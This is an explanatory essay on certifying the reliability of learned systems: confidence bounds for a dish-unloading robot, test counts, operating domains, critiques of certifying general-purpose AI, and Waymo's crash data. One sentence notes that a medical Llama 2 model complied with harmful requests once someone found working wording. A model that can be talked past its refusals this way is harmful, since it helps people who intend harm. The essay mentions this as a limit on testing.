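3. For each kitchen, calculate a lower bound on the robot's true share of clean loads. Each bound has a chance of at most $\beta$ of being wrong.
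4. Choose a standard, such as 99 percent clean loads, and count the kitchens whose lower bound falls short of it. Call this number $k$.
5. Combine these numbers into a lower bound, $1-\varepsilon$, on the share of all kitchens where the robot meets the standard. This bound has a chance of at most $\delta$ of being wrong.

For pass-or-fail results, step 3 uses a standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If all $m$ loads are clean, the bound is $\beta^{1/m}$. With $\beta=0.0001$, a thousand clean loads show that at least 99.1 percent of loads in that kitchen will be clean. A single breakage in the thousand lowers the bound to 98.8 percent, so the kitchen would miss a 99 percent standard even though 99.9 percent of the loads observed there were clean.

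Step 5 is the new part. With 250 kitchens, the chance that at least one of the bounds from step 3 is wrong could be as high as 2.5 percent, which is already more than a company aiming for 99 percent confidence can allow. The theorem therefore lets a few of them be wrong. It requires only that at least $K$ of the $n-k$ passing kitchens have correct bounds, and it finds $\varepsilon$ by solving

$$\Pr[X\geq K]-\left(1-\frac{\delta}{n+1}\right)=\Pr[Y\leq n-K].$$

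Here $X$ is the number of correct bounds among the passing kitchens, if each bound is correct with probability $1-\beta$. $Y$ is the number of substandard kitchens in a random sample of $n$, if a share $\varepsilon$ of all kitchens is substandard. Dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ accounts for trying every value of $K$ and keeping the one that gives the best guarantee.

Suppose all 250 kitchens pass, with $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$. The best choice is $K=248$, and the company can be 99 percent confident that the robot meets the standard in at least 94 percent of kitchens. Reducing $\beta$ to one in 100 million raises that share to about 96 percent, but each kitchen would then need about 1,830 clean loads to pass the 99 percent standard, up from about 920.

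Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. In one, an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges. Two others vary the mass and size of a running or walking figure. In the last, a robot follows instructions about which colored zones to reach and which to avoid. They calculated certificates from at most 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each, then estimated the true figures from 10 million runs per environment. The certificates were valid in every case and close to the true figures, especially where the policies were most reliable.

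The certificate's guarantee depends on what the score measures. Schnitzer and colleagues use "safety" to mean the probability of reaching a chosen level of performance. For the running and walking figures, performance was measured by reward, so those certificates are about competence. The zone task is closer to a safety limit, because a run succeeded only if the robot stayed out of the forbidden zones. The company would likewise have to score breakages or injuries separately from clean plates.

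### How many tests it takes

The arithmetic is easier if each kitchen gives a definite pass or fail, because the earlier calculation for clean loads then works for whole kitchens. To certify a share $s$ of kitchens with 99 percent confidence, the company needs $n$ passes in a row, where $s^n\leq 0.01$:

| Share of kitchens to certify | Passes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44 |
| 95% | 90 |
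| about 98.2% | 250 |
| 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 |

Even with a certified share of 98.2 percent, about 180 of 10,000 customers could have a substandard robot. A single failure in the 250 test kitchens would lower the certified share to 97.4 percent.

Neither this formula nor the full theorem includes any measure of how varied the kitchens are, whereas the bound on practice in safe adaptation grew with the covering number. The difference arises because a learner has to find out what to do in each kind of kitchen, while a tester only has to count how often the robot gets it right. A pollster also only has to count, and so can use the same sample size in a small country as in a large one.

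The tests can still take a very long time. Running 920 loads in each of 250 kitchens means 230,000 loads. At ten minutes a load, one robot running nonstop would need more than four years. The company could instead certify only the next single load in a new kitchen, which takes one load per test kitchen. With 459 clean loads in 459 kitchens, it could be 99 percent confident that at least 99 percent of such loads will be clean. This certificate requires far less testing, but it would still hold if the robot broke something on every load in one kitchen out of a hundred. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend single-run guarantees where even one failure is unacceptable, as in some medical decisions, and guarantees about average performance on a task where a system will work in the same place for a long time.

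Robot researchers rarely run nearly this many tests. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that typical evaluations use fewer than 15 trials per task. Fourteen successes in a row support a claim of only 72 percent reliability at 99 percent confidence. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 trials on three tasks, varying the object's position, the height of the table and the camera angle. They used a statistical model to pick the most informative trial to run next, which typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 compared with random testing. This is a good way to find a robot's weak spots, but the company can't use such trials in the formulas above because those assume random draws.

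### Where breadth makes certification harder

A certificate gives the share of tasks a robot might fail but doesn't identify those tasks. For a dishwasher specialist, the uncertified 1.8 percent consists of tasks in unusual kitchens. For a household robot that does 100 equally common chores, it could include one entire chore. The robot could drop a hot pan every time it cooked and still earn the certificate, because cooking makes up only 1 percent of its tasks.

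To rule this out, the company would have to certify each chore separately. With 100 certificates, it would have to limit the chance of error to 0.01 percent for each to keep the total at 1 percent. Each chore then needs 500 passes to certify 98.2 percent, or 50,000 in all, compared with 250 for the dishwasher specialist. So the number of tests doesn't grow with breadth if the company wants one overall figure, but it grows slightly faster than the number of chores if customers want a promise about each.

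Random sampling is also harder for a generalist. The dishwasher company could draw names from its customer list. The maker of a household robot would need a random sample of everything owners will ask for, and owners may not know what that is until they have lived with the robot for a few months. Testing in employees' kitchens would be easier, but the guarantee would then cover only kitchens like theirs. Schnitzer and colleagues leave to future work the case where real tasks differ from test tasks.

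The guarantee also applies only to the policy that was tested, so the old results no longer hold if the company fine-tunes the robot again. It doesn't cover people who are trying to cause harm either, since they don't choose their requests at random. A language model can refuse every plainly worded harmful request and still comply when someone searches for wording that works, as the medical Llama 2 model did.

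### Writing down where the system may be used

An operating domain is a written statement of the conditions in which a system may be used. Self-driving car engineers call it an operational design domain. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the highest level of driving automation now on the road as one in which the vehicle drives itself, without requiring a human driver, within specified conditions such as location and weather.

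For the dishwasher robot, the domain might list the supported dishwasher models, require a dry floor and good lighting, and forbid operation while a child is in the room. Testers can use it to decide which kitchens to sample, and the company can use it to see what its certificate doesn't cover, such as a wet floor.

A written domain protects people only if the robot stays inside it. The robot has to detect the wet floor or the toddler and then stop safely. The company should test both abilities, since a robot that detects such conditions only half the time will often work outside its certificate. Each condition added to the domain makes the remaining kitchens easier to sample but leaves more customers with a robot that won't start.

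### The argument that general-purpose systems can't be certified

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems, including the people who operate them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* applies its lessons to general-purpose AI. On this view, safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, and a model has no safety level of its own. A knife-handling policy that is safe in a locked washing-up room may be dangerous in a family kitchen, even with the same weights.

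The same paper distinguishes safety from reliability. A very accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if people use it to persecute a minority. Conversely, an unreliable component can be part of a safe system. Aviation uses AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but fresh measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

If safety depends on a model's surroundings, nobody can establish that a model is safe when it might be used anywhere. The paper adds that designers are tempted to keep adding functions to software, because no physical material limits them, until nobody understands what it should or shouldn't do. The engineer Nancy Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility". Building many products on one general model makes the problem worse because it separates the people who make the software from the people who know the kitchen, hospital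 or airport where it will run. The paper concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that simpler, purpose-built systems will often make more sense where safety is critical.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, which is mainly about policing, makes the related argument that errors are easier to measure when a task has a known correct answer. Face matching does, so testers can calculate a tool's error rate and compare it between ethnic groups. One police force can also learn from another's results, because both use the tool for the same task. A summary of a witness statement has no comparable standard, since every sentence in it can be true while an omission makes it misleading. Computer code is unusually easy to check, but a 2025 study cited in the paper found that even code can pass its automatic tests and still be unfit for use.

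This is a serious problem for certification because step 2 of the method needs a score for every run. Adding a human reviewer doesn't easily solve it. An officer can weigh a face match against other evidence without repeating the match, but to check a summary properly, the officer has to read the whole statement, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

### A general model with one job

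A company can also restrict a generalist to a bounded domain. Even if the household model can cook and iron, the company can run it in a machine that only unloads dishwashers in a specified list of kitchens. Testers can then sample those kitchens and count breakages. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues works the same way whether the policy started as a general model or was trained only to unload dishwashers. In the aviation example, too, the forecast is safe to use because of the system around it.

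The policing paper rejects the reply, arguing that a tool built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose however narrow it looks, even if the model performs only one step in a longer process. The tool still inherits the biases the model learned from its training text, the paper argues, along with its fluent but unreliable explanations.

That argument combines how broad a model is with whether testers can measure its success, but the second depends more on the job than on the model's breadth. A police force could use a general model only to decide whether two records refer to the same person. Testers could then measure its errors, and compare them between groups, much as they would for a purpose-built tool. A network trained from scratch to summarize witness statements would be narrow, but testers would have no agreed standard for scoring its summaries.

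A general model still poses some difficulties when it is given a narrow job. It keeps abilities that an unexpected input could trigger, as when the robots in the TRI team's experiments began the wrong task. Its supplier may also update it for reasons unrelated to dishwashers, and each update requires new tests. A company can manage both problems by controlling the inputs and freezing the version it tested, but a narrow network would need fewer of these precautions.

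### Waymo's record

The best-documented case of a learned system in a bounded domain is Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars do one job, but the streets, traffic and pedestrians they encounter vary widely. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026), published in September, reports the latest comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June 2026.

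Waymo reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. It also reports 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected at the human rate.

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarizes a study by Teoh and colleagues, who examined about 50 million driverless miles from an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. They counted all crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt.

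| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, injury crashes per million miles | Difference by Waymo's count | Difference in police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |
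| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's figure. That agreement is reassuring, though both analyses use the same crash reports, which federal rules require Waymo to file, and the same mileage data, which Waymo publishes voluntarily.

The gap in San Francisco shows how much the results depend on the choice of comparison. Waymo's rate there is typical of its fleet, and the 90 percent reduction comes from a very high human rate. Waymo adjusts the human figures toward the denser parts of each city, where its taxis spend more time and crashes are more common. IIHS did not adjust its figures this way and also counted crashes without injuries. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistency over which crashes are police-reportable may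 explain the smaller reduction. The Austin result comes from a small sample from the months after service began.

Waymo also raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

A harder criticism, which the Streetsblog headline states bluntly, is that average human driving is a low standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. It does cite a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its taxis had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving newer cars.

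Waymo's crash record is strong evidence for the conditions it covers. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, and comes from cities without appreciable snow. It also can't yet support a separate conclusion about deaths. To show with 95 percent confidence that a type of crash happens less than once per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one. The figures also combine many versions of the software. For each new version, Waymo relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its domain. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process is working.

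A good average can also hide a weakness in one kind of situation, just as a household robot's certificate can hide a dangerous chore. Teoh and colleagues mention that US transport investigators have opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Neither this one crash nor a citywide average can show whether school zones are a weakness for Waymo's cars.

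Waymo's experience supports the idea that a bounded domain makes convincing evidence possible. The comparison counts crashes, so the same method would work equally well for a car that ran on a general model, although Waymo's results don't show whether such a car would be as safe. Besides a narrow job, the evidence required manual review and published mileage. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 crash records to 977 separate incidents, then read the descriptions and judge each one by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They also identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, two companies whose cars had the same narrow job as Waymo's, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate for either because neither had published its mileage.
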